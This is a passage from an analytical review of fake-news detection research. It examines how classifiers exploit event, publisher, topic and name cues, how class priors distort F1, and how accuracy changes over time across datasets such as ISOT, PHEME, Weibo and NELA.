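Accuracy fell by over 40 percentage points on Twitter15 and Twitter16 and by over 20 on PHEME when the test events were left out of training. The smaller drop on PHEME fits the explanation that classifiers rely on recognising events. Annotators labelled every PHEME tweet separately, so tweets about one event can have different labels, and recognising the event helps less in predicting them. But PHEME has only nine events, and five of them supply 96% of the tweets, so its result depends heavily on which events are in the test set.

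Event keywords probably cause only part of the fall in accuracy. Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain many identical tweets, and an event split removes these copies from training along with the keywords. A model that had memorised whole tweets would therefore also lose accuracy. Removing the duplicates before comparing the two splits would show how much of the fall comes from them and how much from keywords.

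The event split also left strong cues in place. In Twitter15, most publishers post tweets of only one class, so Wu and Hooi added a summary of the publisher's other tweets to the model's input. On Twitter15, this raised the score of a simple network that read a tweet and its replies from 48.7% to 61.8%. They present the method as a way to learn a publisher's style and credibility. That may be useful on a platform where the same accounts keep posting, but the extra accuracy comes from knowing who wrote the tweet, so it would not help with an account the model has no data on.

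Another cue remains because the collectors filled the four classes by merging tweets from several older collections, some of which supplied only one class. Wu and Hooi trained a random forest on two numbers, the count of replies and reposts and the time span over which they arrived. Under the event split, it reached 55.6% on Twitter16 without using any text, well above all eight existing models. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, the same forest scored 26.9%, about the same as guessing.

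### Reversing topic and label

Leaving a topic out of training removes a cue the model could have used. Wan and colleagues used a harsher test in *Truth over Tricks*, in which the cue points to the wrong answer.

Wan and colleagues ran a topic classifier over 16 datasets and split its eight topics into two groups: sports, entertainment, business and health in the first, and lifestyle, science, politics and crime in the second. The training set contained only real items from the first group and only fake items from the second. The test set contained fake items from the first group and real items from the second, so a model that used only the topic would get every item wrong. For comparison, they trained the same model on a random sample of the same size.

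The table shows the results for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with the published percentages converted into numbers of texts.

| Dataset | Test texts | Correct after random training | Correct after topic-paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianchi | 57 | 46 | 20 |
| MultiLingual | 61 | 34 | 23 |
| Pheme | 64 | 51 | 41 |
| Twitter15 | 23 | 17 | 11 |
| Twitter16 | 19 | 15 | 10 |
| NQ-Misinfo | 39 | 32 | 27 |
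| Kaggle1 | 73 | 73 | 70 |
| RumourEval | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Politifact | 35 | 35 | 33 |
| FakeNews | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Gossipcop | 34 | 30 | 29 |
| COCO | 44 | 37 | 36 |
| AntiVax | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Kaggle2 | 77 | 76 | 76 |
| Celebrity | 19 | 12 | 15 |
| Streaming-Misinfo | 45 | 22 | 32 |

Accuracy fell on 12 datasets, stayed level on two and rose on two. Wan and colleagues conclude that detectors suffer substantially from shortcuts of this kind, but the evidence for topic is weaker than the percentages suggest. On RumourEval, accuracy dropped from 81.8% to 63.6%, a difference of two texts out of 11. The 95% confidence interval for 7 correct out of 11 runs from about 35% to 85%. On each of FakeNews, Gossipcop and COCO, the difference is a single text.

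Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some test sets are tiny. They responded by running each experiment five times and reporting the best result, but repeated runs do not add test texts, and reporting only the best one hides how much the results vary. An average over the five runs would have been more informative.

Across all 639 test texts, accuracy was 82% after random training and 73% after topic-paired training. That is 60 fewer texts classified correctly, 26 of them from Tianchi. Without Tianchi, accuracy falls from 82% to 77%. Only on Tianchi is the drop clearly too large to be chance. The results on Pheme and MultiLingual are borderline, which is weak evidence among 16 comparisons. Accuracy rose on Streaming-Misinfo by about as much as it fell on Pheme. A learned link between topic and label cannot explain that rise, because such a link could only have lowered the score.

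Scores after topic-paired training are far above zero on nearly every dataset, so DeBERTa seldom relied mainly on these broad topics, even though those topics predicted every training label perfectly. On Politifact, Kaggle1 and Kaggle2, it must have used some other cue that still worked in the test set. That cue could just as easily be the publisher or the style as anything related to truth. Reversing perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, hurt accuracy more, lowering it on 14 of the 16 datasets.

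The two groups of topics are also too broad to show whether classifiers rely on names. AntiVax consists of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and COCO of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, so dividing either dataset into "health" and "science" separates texts with nearly the same vocabulary. A model's predictions could be unaffected by whether a text is about sport or politics, yet still shift toward "fake" when the text mentions "Clinton". Testing this would require the same reversal with individual names.

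The rest of the study uses a language model to add cues such as a formal tone to the texts, and trained detectors generally did much worse on the altered texts.

### The same election in another dataset

Testing on a different dataset usually changes the topic, the publishers and the labelling method at once. Gautam and Jerripothula trained one model on political news and another on celebrity news, then tested each on the other's test set. The political model's accuracy dropped by 39%, and the celebrity model's by 8%. The experiment doesn't establish whether the subject or some other difference between the two datasets caused these drops.

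Hoy and Koulouri (2022), in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, kept the topic and period the same by choosing four datasets dominated by the 2016 US election. They trained 30 combinations of features and models on each dataset, then measured accuracy on unseen articles from the same dataset and on the other three.

| Training dataset | Same dataset | Average of the other three |
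|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle Fake or Real | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle competition | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet | 54% | 54% |

Judging by these figures, a model can fail completely even when the subject stays the same. If so, general topic words are not enough to explain the failure, and the cause must be publisher cues or names that go with different labels in different datasets. Hoy and Koulouri found signs of both when they used LIME to find the most influential words in 100 articles from each of the three larger datasets. "Reuters" was the strongest sign of "real" in ISOT. "Hillary" was a sign of "fake" in ISOT and in Fake or Real, but a sign of "real" in the competition data. They suggest that this switch may explain why models trained on the competition data did worst.

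A simpler explanation for the 36% is that somebody may have read a dataset's label codes in reverse. Both classes are about equally common in these datasets, so a model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%. A score far below that means the model can partly tell the classes apart but swaps their labels. The keyword lists support this suspicion. "Mr", "Ms" and "York" are among the strongest signs of "fake" in the competition data, but The New York Times is known for putting "Mr" and "Ms" before surnames, and a dataset is unlikely to label that newspaper's articles "fake".

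If the labels are reversed, 36% becomes 64%, and "Hillary" is a sign of "fake" in all three datasets. The apparent switch, which is the study's main evidence about names, would disappear. The other rows would also change, because each average includes the competition data as one of three test sets. Another test set, FakeNewsNet, has only 422 articles in this version. Even models trained on it reach just 54%, so it is a poor test of whether other models transfer. Suppose the ISOT models scored 50% on FakeNewsNet and 36% on the competition data. To average 52%, they would need 70% on Fake or Real, which is a large loss but not a collapse.

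The same doubt applies to the study's preference for linguistic cues, a set of 34 features such as sentence length, pronouns and punctuation. Hoy and Koulouri report that models with these features lost much less accuracy than word-based ones when tested on the competition data. But with reversed labels, a smaller drop in accuracy may mean that a model transfers less well.

In *An Investigation into the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, Hoy (2024) then developed features that describe how a page makes money, such as advertisements, share buttons and affiliate links. These features were less sensitive to the choice of dataset than words were. But they describe the website more than the news report, and the Guardian footer that misled O'Brien's network also came from share buttons.

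Other comparisons also find poor transfer, although they do not separate topics from publishers. *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection* (2022) covers nine datasets and reports that fine-tuned models often lose accuracy on datasets they were not trained on. Letting the model abstain when its confidence was low improved F1 by 0.1 to 0.2 in several experiments. This helps a platform that can pass the skipped items to people, but it does not make the model better at judging them. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors*, found that neural networks tend to perform better on data like their training data and that simpler models transfer better, though no model was best in every test.

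### What remains in ISOT after cleaning

Verma's audit of ISOT avoids some of these difficulties by staying within one dataset and changing one thing at a time. The subject field alone gives an F1 of 1.000, so Verma removed it first. The next problem was the name "Reuters", which appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing the name and the duplicate articles lowered a logistic regression's F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

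The obvious giveaways therefore explain very little of the high score. The remaining signal is easy to learn and is spread over many words. With only 543 training articles, the model reached an F1 of 0.933, and with titles alone it reached 0.927. Deleting the ten strongest words left 0.976, deleting 100 left 0.960, and deleting 1,000 left 0.926. To rule out a fault in the procedure, Verma also trained the model on randomly shuffled labels, which gave a ROC-AUC of 0.497. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random fake article gets a higher "fake" score than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance.

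For the topic split, Verma divided the articles by their subject field. The training set contained Reuters reports on US politics and fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set contained Reuters world news and fake articles filed under "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east". A separate chronological split used earlier articles for training and later ones for testing. The table compares Verma's best simple model with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

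| | Random split | Topic split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake share of the test set | 46.1% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| Simple model, F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9774 |
| Simple model, F1 at 46.1% fake | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9914 |
| Simple model, average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
| DistilBERT, F1 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 | 0.9922 |
| DistilBERT, F1 at 46.1% fake | 0.9993 | 0.6886 | 0.9985 |
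| DistilBERT, average precision | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 0.9999 |

Verma points out that the subject labels used for the topic split also correspond to particular sections or sites and to the time of collection, so the fake articles in the test set may well come from different publishers than those in training. That could make accuracy fall more than a change of topic alone would. Other features of the split make the test easier. The real articles come from Reuters in both the training and test sets, so a model that has learned the agency's style can keep using it. Judging by the labels, many fake articles in the test set are still about American government, so their names and event terms probably overlap with those in training. Near copies may also remain, because Verma removed only exact duplicates.

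### How the class prior changes F1

The simple model's F1 fell by 18.4 percentage points, but the share of fake articles in the test set also fell, from 46.1% to 11.9%. F1 depends on this share even if the model's error rates do not change. Let π be the share of fake items, R the recall and f the false positive rate. Then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)f]

F1 = 2πR / [π + πR + (1 − π)f]

In the topic split, the simple model had a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of about 5.5%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 articles at each class prior.

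| | 11.9% fake | 46.1% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | 119 | 461 |
| True positives | 113 | 438 |
| False negatives | 6 | 23 |
| Real articles | 881 | 539 |
| False positives | 48 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Both columns use the same model with the same error rates. The left column has many more real articles and far fewer fake ones, so false positives make up a larger share of the articles labeled fake.

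Verma confirmed this on the actual articles by keeping all the fake test articles and randomly dropping real ones until 46.1% were fake. The average F1 over 20 draws was 0.9427. With matched class priors, the topic split therefore lowers F1 by about 4.8 points instead of 18.4. Most of the original fall did not come from a reduced ability to tell the classes apart. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the class prior, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9872.

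In the topic split, F1 fell to 0.81 because the false positive rate rose almost tenfold, from 0.6% to 5.5%, and only 11.9% of the articles were fake, which made the extra false positives a larger share of the "fake" outputs. The low share of fake articles would not have lowered F1 this much by itself. With the random split's error rates (a recall of 0.988 and a false positive rate of 0.6%), the formula still gives an F1 of 0.97 at that share, and the chronological split, with 11.3% fake articles, had an F1 of 0.977. For a platform where most news is real, 0.81 is the more realistic figure, and three out of ten "fake" outputs would be wrong.

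Part of the rise comes from a badly placed cutoff. The best cutoff for the topic split would have raised F1 from 0.807 to 0.889 without changing the model. But finding that cutoff requires labelled articles on the new topic, which a developer would not normally have.

Verma's comparison of 0.9995 with 0.9475 on the topic split is not quite fair, because average precision also depends on the class prior. The chronological split is a better baseline because its class prior is almost the same as the topic split's. Its average precision is 0.9964, which is 4.9 points above the topic split's. That gap is nearly as large as the 5.2 points Verma reports, so the difference in class prior explains little of the loss.

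### Why DistilBERT lost more

DistilBERT beat the simple model on the random split but did far worse on the topic split. Its recall there was 0.999, but its precision was only 0.149 because it labelled about 77% of the Reuters world news "fake". This time, F1 is still only 0.689 after correcting for the class prior by assuming that 46.1% of articles are fake.

DistilBERT's ranking of articles declined less than the accuracy of its labels. Average precision fell by 12.9 points to 0.871, and the best possible cutoff would have given an F1 of 0.802. So most fake articles still scored higher than most real ones, but nearly all articles now scored above the cutoff for "fake". A plausible explanation is that the model had learned what Reuters reports on American politics look like and treated anything else as fake.

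Verma chose the final version using validation articles from the training topics, as one has to when no labels exist for the new topic. DistilBERT's F1 on those articles was 0.9995, so the developer would have seen no sign of a problem on the new topic during development.

Verma repeated DistilBERT's training with five random starting points. Average precision on the topic split had a mean of 0.861 across the runs, and the best run, at 0.923, was still below the simple model's 0.9475. Verma concludes that a more powerful model exploits the shortcut more efficiently. The results are consistent with that, but they come from one neural network with standard settings, and power is not the only factor. Logistic regression uses the same word features as the best simple model, yet its average precision fell by 9.7 points to 0.902, below DistilBERT's best run.

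### Later articles and shorter texts

The chronological split barely lowered either model's accuracy. Verma's explanation is that Reuters and the flagged websites kept their house styles throughout 2016 and 2017, so a model that relies on style works just as well on later articles. The period is also short, and many of the same politicians stayed in the news. A good result on later ISOT articles is therefore no evidence that a model assesses claims.

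In the last test, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, the collection of short political statements that Flores and Hao also used. ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance. None of the models was as accurate as labelling every statement "real", which would have been right 56.4% of the time. Every LIAR statement contains at least one word in the ISOT models' vocabulary, so missing vocabulary is not the reason for the poor results.

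Verma calls this the decisive test. It shows that a model can score 99% on ISOT and be useless on another collection, but the reason is less clear. LIAR statements average about 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT articles, and have no headline, picture credit or agency phrasing. The models lost their publisher cues, most of the text and the familiar format at once. Even a BERT model that Flores and Hao trained on LIAR was right only 57.5% of the time, so a model with no ISOT shortcuts might not have done much better. Verma suggests repeating the test on full articles from other publishers, which would keep the format and change only the source.

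## How do the cues change as the news dates change?

Verma's ISOT models performed almost as well on later articles, probably because the period was short and the same publishers kept the same style. Over longer periods, a name that once appeared mostly in false stories can start to appear mostly in true ones, and a classifier trained only once keeps the old association.

### Three changes to keep apart

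Researchers call such changes concept drift. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, use the standard definition, where x is the model's input, y is the label and t is the time:

pₜ(x, y) = pₜ(x) × pₜ(y | x)

Virtual drift is a change in the mix of inputs, pₜ(x), while real drift is a change in pₜ(y | x), the chance that a given input is fake. Horne and colleagues expect mostly virtual drift in news, because real drift would mean that unreliable publishers start producing proper journalism, or the reverse. Their reasoning is plausible for whole articles but not for single words. If x is only the presence of a politician's name, pₜ(y | x) can change as soon as hoaxers lose interest in that politician.

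An analyst should therefore separately measure how often a topic keyword appears, how often the texts containing it are fake, and how the model responds to it. The model's response can change even if the model stays the same, because it may depend on the surrounding words. For example, a neural network may count a name as evidence that a text is fake when it appears next to "emails" but give it no weight next to "memoir".

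Suppose the invented Senator Hale is in the news for two years, and the same model, without retraining, classifies 1,000 fake and 1,000 real items from each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items naming Hale | 100 | 200 |
| Fake share of those items | 80% | 30% |
| False positive rate with the name | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84 of 140 (60%) |
| False positive rate without it | 49 of 980 (5%) | 43 of 860 (5%) |
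| False negative rate with the name | 4 of 80 (5%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Accuracy on items naming Hale | 84% | 57% |
| True positives with the name | 76 of 950 (8%) | 57 of 950 (6%) |
| True negatives with the name | 8 of 939 (1%) | 56 of 873 (6%) |

The model responds to "Hale" the same way in both years, but its accuracy on items with that name falls in the second year because most of them are now real. The word also drops off the keyword list that year because it is equally common among true positives and true negatives, even though this is when the model's reliance on it hurts accuracy most.

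### Following the words from period to period

To track all three changes, the analyst trains a model on the first period and then keeps its weights, vocabulary and cutoff fixed. The analyst divides the later texts into successive periods, such as quarters, with the same number of fake and real items in each, because z grows with the amount of text. For each period, the analyst makes one keyword list from the true positives and true negatives and another from the labels alone.

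The overlap between two lists A and B is the number of words on both, divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of 50 words that share 30 have an overlap of 0.43, because 30 of their 70 distinct words appear in both. Some of the difference between the lists may be due to chance. Randomly splitting the articles from one period into halves and comparing the halves' lists gives a baseline for this. If the halves overlap by only 0.50, then an overlap of 0.43 between two periods is weak evidence of change.

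The next step is to calculate the error rates for texts with and without each word, separately for fake and real items. It should include every word that appeared on any period's list, because otherwise "Hale" would be missing in the second year.

Finally, the analyst trains a second model on recent texts and tests both models on the same later texts. If the new model's false positive rate on "Hale" items is 8% and the old model's is still 60%, the old model's errors probably come from an outdated association. If both rates are about 60%, the items may be difficult to classify. Swapping the name in those items, as with "WikiLeaks" earlier, would show whether the name causes the errors.

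### What a temporal split has to hold steady

A random split mixes news from all dates in the training and test sets, while a temporal split trains on earlier news and tests on later news, which is closer to how a platform would use the model. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which the performance of existing methods fell by about 10% when the split changed from random to temporal.

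Other things usually change along with the date. Publishers open and close, and Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, note that over 30% of the fake news sites active in 2016 had since closed. An election changes the mix of topics, and a new way of collecting articles can change the proportion of articles labeled fake. A drop in accuracy could come from any of these changes.

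A temporal split can also be too easy, because some stories run for years and can appear in both the training and test data. Long-running fake stories may explain why the short-video detector in *T3SVFND* (2025) scored lower on unseen events than on later videos.

A drop in performance can be attributed to time only if the articles on both sides of the date boundary have the same publishers, a similar mix of topics and the same proportion of each class. As with topic hold-outs, the best comparison tests two models on the same articles, one trained on old news and the other on an equal amount of recent news.

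### Names that changed sides

Zhu and colleagues counted names in a collection of posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. The training set has 10,221 items from 2010 to 2017, and the validation and test sets have 6,128 items from 2018. They give figures for ten names.

| Name | Fake share, 2010–2017 | Fake share, 2018 | Change in points | Items, 2010–2017 | Items, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
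| Lionel Messi | 0% | 89% | +89 | 8 | 95 |
| Donald Trump | 3% | 67% | +64 | 29 | 144 |
| McDonald | 54% | 100% | +46 | 24 | 53 |
| Huawei | 0% | 23% | +23 | 21 | 43 |
| Apple | 62% | 74% | +12 | 66 | 86 |
| Beijing | 51% | 32% | −19 | 543 | 197 |
| Jack Ma | 57% | 30% | −27 | 28 | 10 |
| Hong Kong | 73% | 27% | −46 | 212 | 59 |
| Samsung | 65% | 11% | −54 | 54 | 9 |
| Nanjing | 69% | 8% | −61 | 158 | 51 |

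Zhu and colleagues use Trump as their main example. His name became about eight times as common, and the share of items naming him that were fake rose from 3% to 67%. The 3% comes from only 29 items, about one of them fake, but the change is unlikely to be due to chance because the 95% confidence intervals, about 1% to 17% and 59% to 74%, do not overlap. These intervals assume that the items are independent, and several posts may repeat the same rumour.

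It is less clear that a model would learn much from those 29 items. About 75% of training items are real, so if Trump's name were unrelated to the label, about 22 of the 29 items containing it would be expected to be real, compared with the actual 28.

"Hong Kong" is a stronger example. It appeared in 212 training items, and 73% of them were fake, compared with 25% of the whole training set. A model could therefore learn to treat the name as a sign of fake news. In 2018, 27% of the items containing the name were fake, not far above the 20% for all items that year.

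The fake share rose for five names and fell for the other five, so no single adjustment to the constant b could correct for the changes. Zhu and colleagues developed a training method that discounts names. The name counts here cover only the first two changes, not how a model responds.

Murayama and colleagues looked for the same problem, which they call diachronic bias (bias from when a dataset was made), in four English datasets from different years. For each dataset, the table shows names from the ten two-word phrases most strongly associated with the "fake" label, ranked by local mutual information.

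| Dataset | Period | Names tied to "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| MultiFC (fact-checked claims) | Up to 2015 | Barack Obama, Scott Walker, Hillary Clinton |
| Horne17 (election news) | 2016 | Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Bill Clinton, Obama, Ted Cruz |
| Celebrity (gossip) | 2016–2017 | Brad Pitt, Kate Middleton, The Weeknd, Kanye West |
| Constraint (COVID-19 posts) | 2020 | Donald Trump, Bill Gates |

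The names that act as cues change with the news. In MultiFC, the names of Obama's two presidential opponents, John McCain and Mitt Romney, are among the strongest markers of "real". A model trained on those claims would apply associations from earlier campaigns to news about the 2016 campaign.

But the datasets also differ in subject, source and type of text. In Constraint, 98% of the occurrences of "donald trump" are in fake posts, while the markers of "real" include "total number", "states reported" and "our daily". These phrases look like they come from official case counts, and almost any politician's name would look like a sign of a fake post by comparison. In the 2016 articles, 94% of the occurrences of "mr. trump" are in real articles, so the form of a name can reflect a publisher's house style. The lists also come from the dataset labels, not from any model's predictions.

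### Does accuracy fall without topic words?

Horne and colleagues tested a random forest whose input contained no names. It used 197 measurements, such as punctuation, sentence length and the number of emotional words. The articles came from the 2018 edition of NELA, a series of large news collections. They chose 16 mainstream, 16 unreliable and 16 strongly partisan sources, with about 158,500 articles from February to November. They trained the model on two weeks of articles and tested it on each later week.

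After 38 weeks, ROC-AUC had fallen from 0.94 to 0.87 for unreliable against mainstream sources, and from 0.87 to 0.83 for partisan against mainstream ones. The sources stayed the same and the model did not receive individual topic words, so neither new publishers nor those words can explain the drop. A loss over time therefore does not prove that a classifier relies on names. With only the 55 measurements of style in the article text, ROC-AUC fell much further for unreliable sources, from 0.94 to 0.74.

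Testing on unfamiliar publishers lowered performance about as much as the passage of 38 weeks. When Horne and colleagues left ten random sources out of training and tested on those, the average ROC-AUC for unreliable sources started at 0.86 instead of 0.94. Results for individual selections of ten sources ranged from about 0.40 to 1.0.

Retraining every week raised ROC-AUC by up to 0.08 by the end. Training on only the last eight weeks of articles worked nearly as well as training on all past articles.

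Bozarth and Budak tested five published classifiers on a random split and on later articles. Their main collection has 231,600 articles that Twitter users shared between December 2015 and January 2017 in tweets about Trump or Clinton. The two classifiers that use word counts or word vectors did worse on later articles than on the random split. The classifier that uses only style did not; its average ROC-AUC was 0.80 on the random split and 0.82 on later articles.

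This fits the idea that topic words go out of date faster than style. But the word-count classifier also did much worse on unseen websites. Its score on the 2018 NELA articles fell from 0.97 on the random split to 0.72, even though Bozarth and Budak had removed the names of news sites from the text.

### Scandals and the 2016 election

Bozarth and Budak also compared errors by topic. All three text classifiers mislabelled credible articles about scandals, such as the one over Hillary Clinton's pneumonia, more often than credible articles about policy or the election race. Four of the five classifiers missed more fake articles about the election race than about the other two topics. These comparisons are better evidence of a topic effect than a keyword list is, because each one looks only at credible articles or only at fake ones. But the articles were labelled according to their publisher,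 and a fake news site can report a poll correctly, so some of these "errors" may be correct judgements.

Next they tested whether the classifiers make more errors just after a major event. For each scandal, debate, party nomination and the election itself, they trained the classifiers on all earlier articles and tested them on articles from the following three, five or seven days. The text classifiers made about as many errors after these events as after ten randomly chosen dates. Only a classifier based on who shared each article did clearly worse, and its false positive rate was 10 percentage points higher after scandals.

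This is consistent with the topic result, because the test covers every article from those days and only 8.9% of articles in the collection are about scandals. If that share doubled for a week, and the false positive rate was 10 percentage points higher on scandal articles than on others, the overall rate would rise by less than one percentage point. There were also only four scandal dates. The test could therefore miss a substantial effect on articles about the scandals themselves.

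### When the share of fake items changes

Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, measured how much of a loss comes from the class prior. They used Fakeddit, a collection of posts from 22 Reddit communities. Their model took each post's title and image as input. Each post gets its label from its community, much as articles in other datasets get theirs from their publishers.

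Macro F1 was 0.85 on a random split and 0.78 when the training posts ran up to April 2019 and the test posts came from July to November 2019. But the share of real posts also changed, from about one third in training to more than two thirds in the later test.

To separate the two effects, they trained another model on posts up to May 2017 and tested it on five later periods. They then repeated the tests on samples whose class proportions were the same in every period.

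| Test period | Fake share | Accuracy | Accuracy with equal class shares across periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017–Apr 2018 | 76% | 82% | 60% |
| May–Sep 2018 | 73% | 79% | 59% |
| Sep 2018–Feb 2019 | 41% | 48% | 46% |
| Feb–Jul 2019 | 37% | 48% | 45% |
| Jul–Nov 2019 | 31% | 40% | 42% |

Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, but by only 18 when the proportion of fake posts stayed the same, so the change in that proportion accounted for more than half of the fall. The model seems to have labelled too many posts "fake" from the start, which had little effect on accuracy while three quarters of the posts were fake.

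As another control, Stepanova and Ross scored a program that guesses labels at random, in the same proportions as the training data. Its reported accuracy was 76% in the first period and 47% in the last. Given the share of fake news in each period, guessing at one fixed rate can't produce both figures, so the resampled tests are better evidence.

They suggest retraining about once a year because accuracy collapsed between the second and third periods, but one drop in one dataset is not enough evidence to set a schedule. The number of posts also fell by two thirds at that point, then rose more than fivefold in the next period. The mix of communities may have changed too, along with the link between a post's style and its label.

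### Was COVID-19 to blame?

Silva and Almeida report the largest losses in *How concept drift can impair the classification of fake news* (2021). They trained a simple word-based classifier on NELA articles from 2019 and tested it on each month of 2020. Its F1 was around 0.7 in late 2019. In January 2020 it was 39% lower than in December, and in April it was 47% lower.

Silva and Almeida think news about COVID-19 probably caused the fall, because it contained medical terms that the model had not seen in training. But most of the fall happened in January, before the pandemic dominated the news. The collection also changed at New Year, when the number of sources rose from 260 to 519 and the share of unreliable articles rose from a small minority to roughly half. If "unreliable" was the positive class, the higher share alone would have raised F1, so the model's error rates must have got worse,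 which the new publishers could easily have caused.

Another experiment is evidence against missing words as the main cause. Silva and Almeida kept the vocabulary from 2019 but let the model update its weights after its mistakes during 2020. The model had no input for new words such as "covid", yet it started 2020 at about its late-2019 level and then improved. The improvement must have come from new weights on old words.

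COVID-19 seems to have made some difference. The fixed model's F1 was on average 27% lower on pandemic news than on election news, and updating the model reduced the gap to less than 5%.

The size of the loss also depends on the algorithm. Silva, Pires and Almeida repeated the test with three more algorithms in *Incremental Learning for Fake News Detection* (2022). One of them, a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, lost 64% in January, while naive Bayes lost the least of the four.

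Updating worked almost as well when the correct labels arrived up to 20 articles late. But the 2020 collection contains about 4,900 articles a day, so a 20-article delay lasts just minutes. Labels can arrive that fast only if they come from a list of publishers, because a fact-checker needs much longer to assess an article.

### Six years of news in misinfo-general

Verhoeven and colleagues built the misinfo-general benchmark to separate these explanations. It combines the NELA editions from 2017 to 2022, with new labels based on how the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates each publisher. After removing duplicates and damaged texts, they had 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They also masked web addresses and publishers' references to themselves.

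They trained a version of DeBERTa but froze most of its weights. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less sensitive to the class prior than F1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP, TN, FP and FN are the four counts in the confusion matrix. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. Each test below compares articles like those in training with articles that differ from them in one way.

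| What was new in the test articles | MCC on familiar articles | MCC on new articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Year | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| All left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| All right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
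| All conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| All "questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that new kinds of publishers are particularly difficult and that differences between years are smaller than expected. The results for right-leaning and "questionable" publishers clearly support the first conclusion. However, performance dropped slightly more for a new year than for new publishers in general.

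The ordinary publisher test probably underestimates the problem, because the training set still included many different publishers. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained only on the most prolific publisher in each label category, the loss grew from 0.10 to about 0.5.

Their second conclusion rests mainly on another experiment, in which they trained a model on each year and tested it on every year.

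| Test articles from | 2017 model | 2018 model | 2019 model | 2020 model | 2021 model | 2022 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 2018 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 2019 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2020 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 2022 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

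Each row compares old and new models on the same year of news. On 2022 articles, the models from 2020 and 2021 scored 0.45, almost the same as the 2022 model's 0.46, but the 2019 model scored 0.40. Its lower score coincides with a change in the collection. The 2019 and 2020 editions share 52% of the publishers that appear in either, while any two editions from 2020 to 2022 share at least 80%. The 2020 edition is also larger, with 1.02 million articles compared with 0.59 million in the 2019 edition.

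The 2020 model even did better than the 2019 model on 2019 articles (0.47 to 0.44). More training data can explain this, but outdated cues can't. Verhoeven and colleagues likewise suspect that differences between the editions matter more than changes in publishers' style.

Models tested on a different year averaged 0.40 in the grid, a loss of 0.06, but the separate year test showed a loss of 0.13, even though it used only publishers the model had seen in training, which should have made it easier. The reason for the difference is not obvious, so neither figure is a reliable rate of decay.

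Verhoeven and colleagues kept every article with a pandemic keyword, such as "lockdown" or "mask", out of training and found no loss in performance, which seems to contradict Silva and Almeida. But the training set still contained other articles from the same years, many of them probably from the same publishers. The subject was also a poor clue to the label, because 29% of the health and COVID-19 articles in the 2020 edition came from unreliable publishers, the same share as in the whole edition. Learning to recognise the subject would therefore have barely helped a model, so leaving it out of training would have done little harm.

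### Why the results differ

Differences in the news itself probably explain only a small part of why the studies' results differ. Horne and colleagues, Bozarth and Budak, Silva and Almeida, and Verhoeven and colleagues all used NELA articles for at least some of their tests, yet their results vary widely. From 2019 to 2020, Silva and Almeida's F1 fell by 39% in a month, while Verhoeven and colleagues' MCC fell from 0.44 to 0.40. F1 and MCC are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

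One likely reason is the difference in the cues available to the models. Silva and Almeida's classifier has a separate weight for every word, so it can learn the stock phrases of particular sites. Those weights would help little with new sites, and the number of unreliable publishers in misinfo-general rose from 100 in 2019 to 249 in 2020, even in the cleaned data. Verhoeven and colleagues had removed many publisher cues, and their mostly frozen model was less able to memorise the rest. Their model also had less accuracy to lose because its initial score was modest.

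The other likely reason is how strongly words are associated with labels in the dataset. On Weibo, "Hong Kong" was a strong sign of "fake" before 2018 and a weak one afterwards. In NELA, reliable and unreliable publishers cover many of the same stories, so a name usually reveals less about the label. Small losses on NELA therefore don't guarantee small losses for a classifier trained on fact-checked rumours, where a single name can be tied much more strongly to one label.

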